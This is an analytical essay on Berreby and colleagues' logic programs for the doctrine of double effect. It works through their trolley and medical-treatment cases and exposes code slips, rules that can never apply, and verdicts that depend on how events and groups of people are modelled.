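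Berreby and colleagues wrote that this second condition guarantees that the prevented event would otherwise have happened. The code does not quite guarantee this, because it checks the preconditions of the final event but not whether anything else would have stopped the train on the way. If there were a solid barrier on section 3, the workmen would be safe whatever the agent did, but the program would still derive that hitting the onlooker saves them.

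### Rights and the moral rules

The moral layer first classifies events by their effects on rights, which the program represents as special fluents. Berreby and colleagues follow the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress in defining a right as a justified claim on other people or on society. An event is undesirable if one of its direct effects ends a right, desirable if one brings a right about, and indifferent if none does either.

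The article never lists the rights, but its verdicts only make sense if being alive is one of them. Crashes are then undesirable. No event is desirable, because none brings anyone to life, so the only good the agent can do is prevent something bad.

An action fails the condition on the act if it is neither desirable nor indifferent. Pushing and switching do not directly affect anyone's right to life, so both pass.

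Four rules cover means. Each makes an action impermissible if it leads to a good result by way of a bad one, and there are four because a result can be either something that happens or something that the agent prevents:

| The action ... | ... and that event ... |
|---|---|
| causes an undesirable event | causes a desirable event |
| causes an undesirable event | prevents an undesirable event |
| prevents a desirable event | prevents an undesirable event |
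| prevents a desirable event | causes a desirable event |

The trolley cases need only the rule about causing one undesirable event that prevents another:

```
impermissible(A,T) :- occurs(A,T), consequence(A,Harm), prevents(Harm,Threat),
                      undesirable(Harm), undesirable(Threat).
```

To judge proportion, the program weighs each event by the number of people involved in it. The article prints one rule for this, which forbids an action that causes both a desirable event and an undesirable event that weighs more. This rule cannot apply to a trolley case, because trolley cases have no desirable events. Berreby and colleagues mention three further rules without printing them, and one of these rules must compare a harm that the action causes with a harm that it prevents. They report that throwing the switch becomes impermissible if the numbers of people on the two tracks are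 reversed.

The choice rule makes the agent either throw the switch or push, with no option to do nothing. With a bridge but no switch, the constraint against impermissible actions would leave the program with no answer set, whereas Pereira and Saptawijaya's program recommends standing by and watching.

### The two courses of events

The article prints a trace for each action, which lists the events that occur and those that an event with priority blocks:

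| Time | If the agent throws the switch | If the agent pushes the onlooker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent throws the switch; the train also runs from main section 0 to main section 1 | The agent pushes the onlooker onto main section 2; the train runs from section 0 to section 1 |
| 1 | The train runs from side section 0 to side section 1; its run from main section 1 appears as blocked | The train runs from section 1 to section 2 |
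| 2 | The train runs to side section 2 | The train hits the onlooker, which blocks its run to section 3 |
| 3 | The train runs to side section 3 | |
| 4 | The train hits the walker, which blocks any further run | |

After a push, the trace contains the whole causal chain needed for the means rule. The push causes the crash with the onlooker, which prevents the crash with the workmen. Both crashes are undesirable. The push is therefore impermissible, and Berreby and colleagues had to disable the constraint to print this trace.

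After the switch, the crash with the walker is equally undesirable, but it only ends the fluent "the train is on side section 3". The side track does not lead to the workmen, so this crash does not prevent anything bad. The switch itself prevents the crash with the workmen. Because none of the means rules applies and one death does not outweigh five, the program derives that the switch is permissible.

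At time 0 in the trace for the switch, the train moves onto the side track and along the main track simultaneously. The program counts the switch as saving the workmen because throwing it ends the fluent "the train is on main section 0". In the simulation, however, the train has already left for main section 1, and only the unexplained block on its next run saves the workmen.

Without the block, the train would continue along both tracks and kill all six people. The printed rules would still permit the switch. The means rules trace a benefit back to a harm, and the proportion rules weigh a benefit against a harm, so none of them would apply when there is no benefit.

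### One rule for means and intention

Double effect has separate conditions on intention and means, but the program has rules only for means. Berreby and colleagues argue that using an event as a means is equivalent to intending it, so an unintended side effect cannot be a means. They conclude that the two conditions amount to the same thing computationally, "unless intentions are explicitly modelled".

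This argument shows only that every means is intended. Merging the conditions also requires that everything intended be a means, which is false for goals. Suppose the agent hates the walker and throws the switch to kill him. His death is the agent's goal, so the action fails the condition on intention, although the death is not a means to anything. The trace is the same as before, so the program still permits throwing the switch. The program has no entry for what the agent wants, which is the limit stated in the proviso.

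The missing goal also causes the opposite mistake. On Foot's account, a means is a means to something the agent is aiming at, but the program treats a harm as a means if it leads to any good event. Suppose the walker is an organ donor, and his death allows a transplant that restores a stranger's health. If health is a right, the crash with the walker is an undesirable event that causes a desirable one, so the program forbids the switch even if the agent knew nothing about the transplant. The article does not discuss this case, but the verdict follows from its rules.

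A program that treats means and intention as one condition also cannot express Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, on which agents do not always intend their means. Berreby and colleagues listed triple effect as future work that would require representing intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord keep the two conditions separate in their system, and Sarmiento and colleagues do so in their summary of the doctrine.

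### Two rules that can never apply

Berreby and colleagues report verdicts only for the push, the switch and the switch with the numbers reversed. The results in the rest of this section come from applying the article's rules by hand to other cases, after correcting some slips in the printed code. For example, the rule about the act derives `impermissible(A)`, but the constraint uses `impermissible(A,T)`. A solver treats these as unrelated predicates, so the program as printed would never reject an action for being bad in itself.

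Two of the four means rules can never apply. Both begin with an action that prevents a desirable event, and an event counts as prevented only if it never occurs. But both rules also require that event to cause or prevent another, and under the definitions of `consequence` and `prevents`, only an event that occurs can cause or prevent another.

These rules would still be wrong if prevented events could have hypothetical consequences. One would describe an agent who stops a good event that would have prevented a bad one. The bad event then happens, so the agent has done harm twice without using harm to achieve anything good. The other would describe an agent who stops a good event that would have led to another good event, so both are lost. To capture harm as a means, the rules would need to describe an agent who stops a good event that would have caused something bad or prevented something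 good.

As a result, the program cannot detect when an agent deprives people of something as a means. Suppose a commander turns back a food convoy so that a hungry town will surrender. The town's hunger is the commander's means, as the deaths are for the terror bomber. If the modeller represents the harm only as a delivery that never happens, no undesirable event occurs, and the program permits the blockade. The program could forbid the blockade only if the modeller also encoded starvation as an event.

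### How grouping people changes the verdict

The proportionality rule compares one undesirable event with one desirable event at a time, without adding up weights. Two undesirable events of weight 3 therefore pass against a desirable event of weight 5, while a single undesirable event of weight 6 fails.

If the unprinted rule for prevented harms has the same form, the way the modeller groups people can reverse the verdict on the switch:

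| People on the side track | People on the main track | Killed / saved | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 1 | One group of 5 | 1 / 5 | 1 against 5 | Permissible |
| Two groups of 3 | One group of 5 | 6 / 5 | 3 against 5 | Permissible |
| One group of 6 | One group of 5 | 6 / 5 | 6 against 5 | Impermissible |
| One group of 2 | Five groups of 1 | 2 / 5 | 2 against 1 | Impermissible |

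In the second and third rows, the same six people die to save the same five. In the last row, the agent is not permitted to save five people if two others die as a result, because the modeller has listed the five individually.

For the same reason, an extra benefit can make an action impermissible. An action that causes a harm of weight 4 and a benefit of weight 5 is permissible, but it becomes impermissible if it also causes a benefit of weight 1, because the harm outweighs that smaller benefit.

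The second row assumes that both groups of three stand on the same section and that the train hits them at the same moment. Berreby and colleagues intended at most one automatic event to occur at a time, but only the modeller's priorities enforce this. If one crash had priority over the other, it would stop the train, and three of the six people would survive. The group's 2017 program adds up the weights of all an action's consequences, so it no longer depends on this grouping.

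### Harm for no reason

Suppose there are no workmen on the track, and the agent pushes the onlooker in front of the train anyway. Pushing is not bad in itself. The death leads to nothing good, so it is not a means, and there is no benefit for it to outweigh. The program therefore permits the push, even though it forbids the same push when it would save five people.

This description is complete. The doctrine of double effect applies to actions with both good and bad effects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls its permission to cause death as a side effect a special one. A separate rule has to forbid pointless killing, and the program doesn't contain one. Berreby and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that the doctrine does not cover actions with only bad effects and recommended combining it with a principle that does.

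### Events as the unit of judgment

The program handles some cases it was not written for. The loop case needs only one extra line, stating that the train can run from side section 3 to main section 4. Hitting the walker then prevents the crash with the workmen, and the program forbids throwing the switch, as double effect requires. The program also gives the right answer when a man in armour stops the train and survives but flying debris kills a passer-by, provided the modeller writes the debris as a separate event. The passer-by's death is not a means, because it does not stop the train.

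Other cases go wrong because the rules judge whole events by their listed effects. The program forbids pushing a dead body off the bridge to stop the train, just as it forbids pushing a living person, because ending a life is a listed effect of a crash and no rule checks whether the person was alive beforehand. Sarmiento and colleagues describe a similar problem in programs that only compare the start and end of a scenario. If a hitman shoots somebody on the track before the train is diverted, such programs attribute the death to the agent at the switch. The 2015 program traces individual events, but it would still count the train's crash into the dead person as a harm.

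The program also has difficulty with the tactical bomber case. If a single explosion destroys an arms factory, which prevents an attack on a city, and also kills the people living next door, the explosion is an undesirable event that prevents another undesirable event. The program therefore treats it as a means and forbids the bombing, even though the deaths contribute nothing to saving the city. If the modeller writes the destruction of the factory and the destruction of the houses as two events, the program permits the bombing. But if the modeller split the train's collision with the onlooker into an impact and a death, the program would permit the push.

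The program always treats an event that directly ends one right and brings about another as a means, because every event is a consequence of itself. It would forbid a leg amputation that restores a patient's health if keeping the leg and being healthy were both rights. Aquinas's original observation was that a single act can have two effects, but the program cannot permit such an act if both effects are direct and concern rights.

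The relation `consequence` also does not record when events happened, so a later event can count as the cause of an earlier one. For example, a siren sounds before a demolition and people leave the area, then the blast injures a worker and sets off the siren again. The program links the blast to the siren and the siren to the evacuation, so it classifies the harmful blast as a means of getting people to safety. The 2017 version adds time points to avoid such links.

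The rules for `prevents` have a similar flaw because they check whether a precondition is missing at any time. If the workmen step onto the track at time 1, they are not on the track at time 0, so the program derives that hitting the onlooker did not save them and permits the push. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, rewrote the rule so that the other preconditions only need to hold simultaneously at some later time.

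### Has the moral reasoning moved to the program?

Berreby and colleagues largely succeeded in moving the moral reasoning about means from the programmer to the program. The program derives the connection between the onlooker's death and the rescue from facts about how trains and people move, and no entry labels the death as intentional or as the cause of the rescue. It can also judge a new case, such as the loop, without new moral rules, so it avoids the problem they criticized in Pereira and Saptawijaya's labels.

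The published evidence for this is thin, since the two main verdicts were known in advance and either could be reached with only one of the four means rules. Berreby and colleagues planned to generate new dilemmas to test the doctrine. Even a few would probably have shown that two of the rules never apply and that the program permits pointless killing.

The other conditions depend more heavily on the modeller. Whether an act is bad in itself depends on which effects the modeller lists as direct, and whether anything is bad at all depends on the list of rights. The list of rights is openly part of the moral layer, where a critic can find it and object to it. But the grouping of people and the division of what happens into events are part of the supposedly neutral description, and either can reverse a verdict. Physics can settle whether the onlooker would stop the train, but there is no comparable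 way to settle whether five workmen are one group or five, or whether an explosion is one event or two. A modeller who has to decide is therefore still doing some of the moral reasoning.

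## The 2017 medical dilemma: how the definition of good changes the verdict

In the 2015 program, the list of rights and the rules for judging actions belong to the same moral layer. Berreby and colleagues separated them in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, so a modeller can change what counts as good without changing the rules for double effect. They tried this on a doctor's choice between three treatments. When they replaced one definition of good with another, double effect permitted a treatment it had previously forbidden, although the treatment cured and killed the same number of patients as before.

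### Four modules

The framework has four modules, and each passes its results on:

| Module | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent's action, the initial situation and a specification of events | An event trace: what occurs and which fluents hold at each time |
| Causation | The event trace and the same specification of events | A causal trace |
| The Good | A list of rights or values, their weights, and the events that respect or violate them | A valuation of each event |
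| The Right | The causal trace, the valuation of events, and extra entries such as the aim of an action | A verdict on each action under each theory |

Berreby and colleagues describe the action and causation modules as free of ethics. The other two modules reflect moral philosophers' distinction between the good and the right. In consequentialist theories such as utilitarianism, whether an action is right depends on how much good it produces, so these theories need a theory of the Good. Deontological theories are based on duties and prohibitions, and some of them don't need a theory of the Good. Double effect needs both modules because it restricts the means an agent may use and also weighs benefits against harms. *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey by Tolmeijer et al. (2020), classes the framework as a hybrid in which neither consequentialism nor deontology dominates.

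Each action runs in its own numbered simulation, and all the simulations belong to one answer set. This improves on the 2015 program, which put each action in a separate answer set and so could not compare them. A rule can now forbid an action because another has better results, as utilitarianism requires.

### Values and rights

The framework offers two theories of the Good. Under a theory of values, an event is good if it displays a value, such as helpfulness, and bad if it displays the opposite. With the variables spelled out, the rules are:

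```
good(Event,People,Value) :- effect(Event,involves(People)),
                            effect(Event,displays(Value)), value(Value).
bad(Event,People,Value)  :- effect(Event,involves(People)),
                            effect(Event,neg(displays(Value))), value(Value).
```

Here `People` is the number of people involved. An event that displays neither the value nor its opposite is neutral.

Under a theory of rights, nothing that involves people is neutral:

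```
bad(Event,People,Right)  :- effect(Event,involves(People)),
                            effect(Event,neg(Right)), right(Right).
good(Event,People,Right) :- effect(Event,involves(People)),
                            not effect(Event,neg(Right)), right(Right).
```

An event is bad if it violates a right and good if the program cannot derive that it does. Berreby and colleagues chose this definition because an event either violates a right or doesn't. In the 2015 program, an event that did not affect any right was indifferent.

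They trace the rights theory to the philosopher Robert Nozick's phrase "utilitarianism of rights", which describes the view that the good to be maximised is nobody's rights being violated. Nozick did not hold this view. As a Pomona College page on Nozick explains, he thought rights limit what people may do and are not goals to pursue, so a sheriff may not kill an innocent person even to prevent more deaths.

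The program then gives each good or bad aspect of an event a number:

weight = people involved × weight of their group × weight of the value or right

For example, an event that helps five children scores 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 if the modeller gives children a weight of 2 and helpfulness has a weight of 3. An event's overall weight is the sum of its good aspects minus the sum of its bad ones, and an action's weight is the total weight of all the events it causes.

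### The double-effect rules

The doctrine itself takes four rules. With clearer variable names, and an underscore wherever a rule ignores an entry, they are:

```
imp(dde1,Action) :- act(Action), bad(Action,_,_).
imp(dde2,Action) :- act(Action), cons(Sim,Action,_,Harm), bad(Harm,_,_),
                    cons(Sim,Harm,_,Benefit), good(Benefit,_,_).
imp(dde3,Action) :- imp(benefitsCosts,Action).
per(dde,Action)  :- act(Action), not imp(dde1,Action),
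                    not imp(dde2,Action), not imp(dde3,Action).
```

The rule `dde1` forbids an action that is bad in itself. `dde2` forbids an action that causes a bad event which causes a good one. This rule covers both means and intention, which the group had already merged in 2015. `dde3` is meant to forbid an action whose total weight is negative, using the result of a separate principle that compares benefits with costs. If none of these rules applies, the action is permissible.

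The article quotes the fourth condition in its traditional form, but the program only requires that the total not fall below zero.

### Three treatments

A doctor has three experimental treatments for a disease that is harrowing and difficult to live with. Each has known results for a group of 100 patients:

| Treatment | Cured | Dead | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
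| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Thirty of Gamma's 50 cures depend on transplanting organs from the 30 people who die. Without a transplant, the recipients would have died too.

Giving a treatment is an action, while cures, deaths and the absence of any change are automatic events that follow from it. The program represents the success rates as exact numbers of patients, so the doctor is certain of the totals.

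Berreby and colleagues first assume that the doctor values helpfulness. Curing someone displays it, killing someone displays its opposite, and leaving someone unchanged does neither. They then replace this value with a right to life, which only killing violates. The double-effect rows of their two results tables are:

| Theory of the Good | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value: helpfulness | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
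| Right: life | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

### Why Alpha becomes permissible

The article doesn't print the totals under the theory of rights, but they follow from its rules. All the weights are 1, so the only difference is how the program counts patients whose condition does not change:

| Treatment | Total under helpfulness | Total under the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 − 20 = −5 | 15 + 65 − 20 = 60 |
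| Beta | 30 − 25 = 5 | 30 + 45 − 25 = 50 |
| Gamma | 50 − 30 = 20 | 50 + 20 − 30 = 40 |

If good is defined as helpfulness, the 65 patients whom Alpha leaves unchanged add nothing to the total, which is −5 because the deaths outweigh the cures. If good is defined by the right to life, each of those 65 is a good outcome because the drug did not kill them. The total rises to +60, and Alpha passes the proportionality test.

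Cures no longer affect the total. Each survivor counts as +1 and each death as −1, so the total for 100 patients is always 100 minus twice the number of deaths. A drug that killed 20 people and cured nobody would also score 60, and double effect would permit it. Double effect would even permit a drug that killed 49 and cured nobody. A doctor seems to have no proportionately grave reason to prescribe either drug.

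The reversal also depends on one line in the scenario description, which states that an event "involves" the patients it leaves unchanged. Without this line, the 65 patients would not be counted, Alpha's total under the right to life would return to −5, and double effect would forbid Alpha again. The line does not affect who is cured or who dies. Only the moral rules use the fluent `involves`, so part of the theory of the Good is in the scenario description, which is supposed to be neutral.

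Adding rights to the list can cause worse problems. Suppose the modeller adds a right to property, which none of the treatments affects. Every event that involves people, including the deaths, now counts as good for property. A drug that kills all 100 patients scores −100 for life and +100 for property, a total of 0, so it passes the test of proportion. The extra principle against purely harmful actions would not rule the drug out, because respecting the dead patients' property counts as a good consequence.

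The definition of good can also change what counts as a means. Suppose the modeller adds an event in which the hospital informs the family after a death. Under the right to life, this event is good because it involves people and does not kill them. Each death then counts as a means to something good, so `dde2` forbids all three treatments. Under helpfulness, informing the family would be neutral unless the modeller decided otherwise, and the verdicts would stay the same.

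### Why Gamma stays forbidden

Gamma fails `dde2` because giving it causes 30 deaths, and those deaths cause 30 cures. This condition does not depend on the totals, and Gamma's total is positive under both theories, so proportion does not rule it out. Killing is bad and curing is good whether the doctor cares about helpfulness or the right to life, so switching between them does not change this verdict.

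The link between the deaths and the cures comes from one line in the scenario:

```
effect(kill(X,group(gamma)), posImpact(X,group(gamma))) :- people(X).
```

The line means that killing a number of people has a positive impact on the same number. If the modeller removed it and wrote that Gamma cures all 50 patients directly, double effect would permit Gamma under both theories. That would misdescribe the treatment, so the verdict should depend on this line. But the line doesn't represent the transplant as a separate event, so it also leaves out the question of who decides to carry out the transplant. The group returned to that question when it recoded the dilemma in 2018.

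### How many cures is a death worth?

Beta is the only treatment that double effect permits under helpfulness, and it passes by just five patients. That margin depends on assuming that one cure makes up for one death. Berreby and colleagues call their weight for helpfulness trivial because the scenario has only one value, but the choice to use only one value is not trivial, because it gives curing and killing equal and opposite weights.

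The 2017 paper calculates the "net gain in terms of lives saved" by subtracting deaths from cures, but it describes the disease as difficult to live with, not as fatal. Most people would presumably consider death worse than staying ill. If a death counted for more than 1.2 cures, Beta would fail the test of proportion as well. A modeller could achieve this by adding a second value, respect for life, also with a weight of 1, which killing violates and curing does not affect. Each death would then cancel out two cures, giving totals of −25 for Alpha, −20 for Beta and −10 for Gamma, and double effect would forbid all three.

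The group later recognised that adding everything up has drawbacks. LIP6's *Qualification et quantification du Bien et du Mal*, a proposal for a doctoral project under Bourgne's supervision, notes that a simple sum can make a solution acceptable even if it concentrates all the misery on a few people. It adds that people often consider doing harm worse than failing to do good, which a single continuous scale cannot express, and suggests studying separate scales for good and bad.

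The program also makes a more mundane mistake in counting, because it names each event after the number of people involved. If a trial includes two groups of 20 cures, the program treats them as the same event and counts them once. Suppose Gamma cured 20 patients directly and killed 20 others, whose organs cured 20 more. The correct total under helpfulness would still be 20, but the program would get 0, so a utilitarian doctor using it would switch to Beta.

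### A rule that calls the wrong name

As printed, `dde3` can never apply. It checks whether an action is impermissible under `benefitsCosts`, but the article names that principle `benCosts`. No rule derives anything about `benefitsCosts`, so the condition is always false. The French version of the article, *Cadre Déclaratif Modulaire pour Représenter et Appliquer des Principes Éthiques* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017), contains the same mistake.

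This mismatch affects the main result because only `dde3` can forbid Alpha, since giving the drug is not bad in itself and its deaths do not lead to any cures. As printed, the code would permit Alpha under both theories of the Good, so the verdict would not reverse. The published table lists Alpha as forbidden under helpfulness, so Berreby and colleagues presumably ran a version in which the names matched.

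A wrong name is easy to fix, but here it silently removes a prohibition because the program treats actions as permissible by default. If the program had to prove that an action met all four conditions, the same mistake would have made every action impermissible, and somebody would have noticed.

### The aim that double effect ignores

The 2017 framework does have a way of stating what an agent wants. The entry `aim(A,E)` means that the aim of action A is to bring about event E, and the modeller writes it by hand. In the medical dilemma, the doctor's aim is to cure. However, only the rule for Kant's ethics uses this entry:

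```
imp(kant,Action) :- act(Action), cons(_,Action,_,Event), not aim(Action,Event),
                    effect(Event,involves(_)).
```

The rule is based on Kant's principle that people must never treat anyone merely as a means. It forbids any action that causes an event involving people, unless that event is the action's aim.

Double effect has a condition on intention, so it has at least as much use for aims as Kant's principle does. Without them, the program still cannot detect harm as a goal, as in 2015. Under both theories of the Good, it permits a doctor to give Beta in order to kill the 25 patients who will die from it. One more rule would be enough to fix this:

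```
imp(ddeAim,Action) :- act(Action), aim(Action,Harm), bad(Harm,_,_).
```

The permission rule would also need to check `ddeAim`. Berreby and colleagues acknowledged that the framework handled intentions only implicitly and planned to represent them properly in later work.

The Kantian rule includes aims but no test for means, so it also gives strange verdicts. It would forbid a harmless drug that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged, because the lack of change in that patient involves a person and is not the doctor's aim. Yet it would permit a poison that killed everyone who took it, if killing them was the aim.

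Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, avoid the second problem by requiring that anyone treated as a means also benefit from one of the agent's goals, and that none of the goals harm them. They offer two readings of "treated as a means" and let the modeller choose. The narrower reading covers people affected by something that helps to bring about a goal, so it allows harmful side effects. The broader reading covers everyone affected by the action's consequences, and the Paris rule is closer to this one. The narrower reading would separate Gamma from the other treatments, much as `dde2` does, provided the modeller listed patients as affected by the deaths and cures but not by the giving of the drug.

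### What the modules make possible

The framework includes eight theories of the Right, and all of them judge the same simulations. Four are enough to show where double effect differs from its rivals:

| Theory of the Right | Permitted under helpfulness | Permitted under the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits against costs | Beta, Gamma | Alpha, Beta, Gamma |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |
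| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Kantian rule | None | None |

Double effect and the plain comparison of benefits and costs disagree only about Gamma. Both use the same totals and the same causal trace, so the restriction on means must account for the whole difference. The separate programs that Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote for each trolley case could not have isolated the effect of this restriction as neatly.

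Act utilitarianism permits only the action with the highest total. When good is defined as helpfulness, that action is Gamma, which double effect forbids because of how the cures come about. When good is defined by the right to life, it is Alpha, which has the fewest deaths. Double effect also permits Alpha, but it doesn't forbid Beta merely because Alpha scores higher. Berreby and colleagues distinguish theories that compare the available actions, like act utilitarianism, from those that judge each action separately, like double effect.

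If the doctor could also prescribe a placebo that left all 100 patients unchanged, it would score 0 under helpfulness and 100 under the right to life. Act utilitarianism under the right to life would then forbid all three real treatments. Double effect would permit the placebo, and its verdicts on the three real treatments would not change.

The Kantian rule does not depend on the theory of the Good, so replacing that theory cannot change its verdict. It forbids all three treatments because of the deaths, and so does the framework's code of conduct against killing. The code of conduct is closer to Nozick's view of rights than the theory of rights named with his phrase is, because it rules out killing instead of weighing it against other people's survival.

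Berreby and colleagues built the dilemma to produce disagreement, and the French version describes it as a toy example that is not meant to be realistic, so it is weak evidence of how often these theories would disagree in a real hospital. Tolmeijer et al. list the framework among systems that their developers evaluated only informally, with example scenarios. This was normal for the field. More than half of the systems they surveyed had an informal evaluation or none, and there were no benchmarks.

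The choice of example also hides the 2017 version's loss of rules for prevention. Its causation module covers only what an event causes, but in the trolley cases the only benefit is that a crash is prevented. If the modeller lists only crashes as involving people, deaths are the only events with a moral value. The program would then forbid both *switch* and *push* as disproportionate if the name in `dde3` were corrected, and permit both if it were left as printed. Either way, the framework could no longer distinguish the two cases for which the group had first programmed the doctrine.

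## The 2018 extensions: events coded as choices and events coded as automatic

In their long French article of 2018, Berreby and colleagues restored the prevention rules that the 2017 framework lacked, and applied the same double-effect rules to the trolley problem and the medical dilemma. They also changed the causal rules so that one event can cause another only if the second is automatic. A causal chain therefore ends wherever somebody makes a choice, which affects what can count as a means.

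The modeller decides which events are choices. In the medical dilemma, a doctor would normally have to decide to carry out the organ transplants, but the French article codes them as automatic.

### The medical dilemma, group by group

The new version divides the 100 patients into 20 groups of five and gives each group one of six variants of the disease. The doctor knows how common each variant is but cannot test for it, so everyone has to get the same drug.

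| Variant | Patients | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 15 | Cures | No effect | Kills |
| g2 | 20 | Kills | No effect | Cures |
| g3 | 25 | No effect | Cures | No effect |
| g4 | 25 | No effect | Kills | No effect |
| g5 | 10 | No effect | No effect | Kills |
| g6 | 5 | No effect | Cures | Kills |

The totals are the same as in 2017. The program no longer treats two equally large sets of cures as a single event, because each cure or death now specifies a particular group.

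The transplant is now a separate event. It requires a dead donor group and a living recipient group that is still sick, and both must have received Gamma. Gamma kills six groups at time 1, and at time 2 their livers cure six others, which adds 30 cures to the 20 the drug achieves directly. In the causal trace, giving Gamma causes the death of group 1, which causes the transplant to group 8.

Nobody can donate or receive a liver twice, so the modeller ranks competing transplants, with lower-numbered groups first. The 2015 priority rule let merely possible events block competing events, so under that rule only one of the six transplants would have gone ahead at time 2.

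Berreby and colleagues explain that coding the transplant as automatic makes the doctor's decision part of the action of giving Gamma. Giving Gamma then means following the whole Gamma protocol, with no chance to change it along the way.

With helpfulness as the only value, double effect permits only Beta, for the same reasons as in 2017. The article then adds a second value, respect for the dead, which every transplant violates. This lowers Gamma's total from 20 to −10, so Gamma now also fails a plain comparison of good and bad effects. The double-effect verdicts stay the same.

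The article also corrects the theory of rights that had made Alpha permissible in 2017. An event is now good only if it restores a right, so the 65 patients whom Alpha leaves unchanged no longer count as a benefit of the treatment. If the right to life were the only right, none of the treatments would do any good by this definition. The totals would be −20, −25 and −30, and all three treatments would be impermissible under double effect.

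As in 2017, the printed rule for proportion contains the wrong name for a principle. The published tables are consistent with the correct name, which the calculations below also use.

### Two people on the side track

The 2018 trolley case puts two people on the side track. Throwing the switch therefore kills two people and pushing the onlooker kills one, while either action saves the five workmen. This separates principles that would give the same answer if both actions killed one person:

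| Principle | Push | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful actions | Permitted | Permitted |
| Least total harm | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Benefits against costs | Permitted | Permitted |
| Act utilitarianism | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Ban on killing | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Permitted |

Of the six, only double effect permits the switch and forbids the push, which here means choosing the action that kills more people.

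The simulation is also cleaner than in 2015, when the train ran along both tracks at once. Actions now have priority over the train's movement, so the train waits on its section while the agent acts. When the train moves, it leaves the section it was on. Stopping for one time step is unrealistic, but it doesn't affect the verdicts here.

The French article also refines the 2015 definition of prevention. The prevented event's other preconditions now only have to all be true at the same time at some later moment, so workmen who step onto the track slightly late count as saved.

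The definition still does not check whether something else would have stopped the train. If a solid barrier already protects the five workmen, the program still counts them as saved by the switch. Since five lives saved outweigh the two deaths on the side track, the program permits the agent to kill two people even though this saves no one.

The French article simplifies the double-effect rules. Of the 2015 program's four rules about means, it keeps the two that can apply. An action is impermissible if it causes a bad event that either causes a good event or prevents another bad one. Proportion is now tested by the general comparison of benefits and harms, so double effect can never permit an action that this comparison rejects. The 2015 program permitted pushing the onlooker when there is nobody to save, but this action now fails the comparison with a total of −1.

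Berreby and colleagues also measured the program's running time. A solver first replaces the variables in each rule with all the names that might fit, and this becomes slow when it loads every module at once. Running the modules in turn lets each one start from the conclusions of the one before. This cut the time from 14 seconds to 1.8 for the medical dilemma, and from 1.7 seconds to 0.12 for the trolley problem. In the medical case, simulating the events took 1.6 of the 1.8 seconds, while deriving the causal trace took only 0.04 and judging the treatments by all the ethical principles took 0.16.

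### Causing, enabling, preventing and excluding

The French article limits causes to automatic events without much discussion. In *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, Berreby and colleagues give the reason that people can be fully responsible for their own actions and for the automatic events these cause, but not fully causally responsible for what other people choose to do. The paper therefore has four relations, two leading to automatic events and two leading to "volitions", which include both actions and omissions.

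| Relation | What the first event does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Makes true a precondition of an automatic event, which then occurs | Pat attacks Sam, which causes Sam's injury |
| Enables | Makes true a precondition of an action or omission, which then occurs | John tells Pat where Sam is, which enables the attack |
| Prevents | Removes a precondition of an automatic event, which then does not occur although everything else was in place | A driver stops the car, which prevents a collision with somebody on the road |
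| Excludes | Removes a precondition of an action, so that nobody gets the chance to perform it or decline it | A passer-by gives no first aid, which excludes taking the injured driver to safety |

Causing is transitive. If one event causes a second, and the second causes, enables, prevents or excludes a third, the first has the same relation to the third. Berreby and colleagues do not extend this to the other relations because they think doing so would require taking a philosophical position. For example, it is not obvious how to describe an event that enables somebody else to prevent something.

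An omission occurs when an agent could perform an action but does not. It does not change the world, but for causal purposes it has the opposite effects of the action. For example, omitting to turn off a light counts as making it true that the light is on.

This would make it possible to judge standing by, which was not an option in the 2015 program. The paper does not apply its omissions to double effect, but the result for the 2018 trolley case can be worked out by hand. An agent who does not throw the switch keeps the train on the main track, which causes the crash with the five and prevents the crash with the two. The total is −3, so standing by would be impermissible. An agent who does not push the onlooker only keeps the onlooker off the track. Under the preconditions the modeller has listed, the train does not need the onlooker's absence to run, so this omission does not cause the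 five deaths and would be permissible. The agent would then have a duty to throw the switch but not to push, whereas double effect as philosophers usually state it permits throwing the switch without requiring it.

### What would have happened otherwise

The same paper adds four tests for judging how much responsibility a causal relation carries. Each takes a choice that already has one of the four relations to an outcome and compares what happened with other ways the story could have gone:

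- **Counterfactual validity.** Without the choice, and with everyone else acting as before where they still could, the outcome would not have occurred. Suppose a state refuses a man asylum and he kills himself. The relation is valid if he would have lived had the state granted it.
- **Cruciality.** No other choice could have led to the outcome. If only a man's doctor could have noticed his drug use and stopped it early, the doctor's role is crucial. If any of his relatives could have done so, it is not.
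- **Extrinsic necessity.** The outcome would have occurred without the choice, whatever anyone did. Somebody keeps money found on the floor, but another person would certainly have kept it otherwise.
- **Elicited necessity.** Once the agent has made the choice, nobody can avert the outcome. A cook lights an oven and leaves, knowing that no one else can come in to turn it off, and a fire starts.

To run these tests, the program builds a tree of simulations. It first reverses one choice at a time, then simulates every other combination of choices that becomes possible. In the paper's example, Paul finds an injured driver, gives first aid, takes the driver to safety and calls for help, and the driver recovers fully. Without the call, the driver would recover only partially, so the call passes the test of validity. But the call is not crucial, because in another branch Paul doesn't call and later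 helps the driver through muscle rehabilitation, which also leads to a full recovery.

Berreby and colleagues suggest that extrinsic necessity tends to reduce responsibility and that the other three properties tend to increase it, though they don't make this a rule. For example, a driver who hits a jaywalker on a motorway may be less to blame if the next car would have hit the jaywalker anyway, but a member of the mob who carries out a murder isn't less to blame just because a colleague would otherwise have done it.

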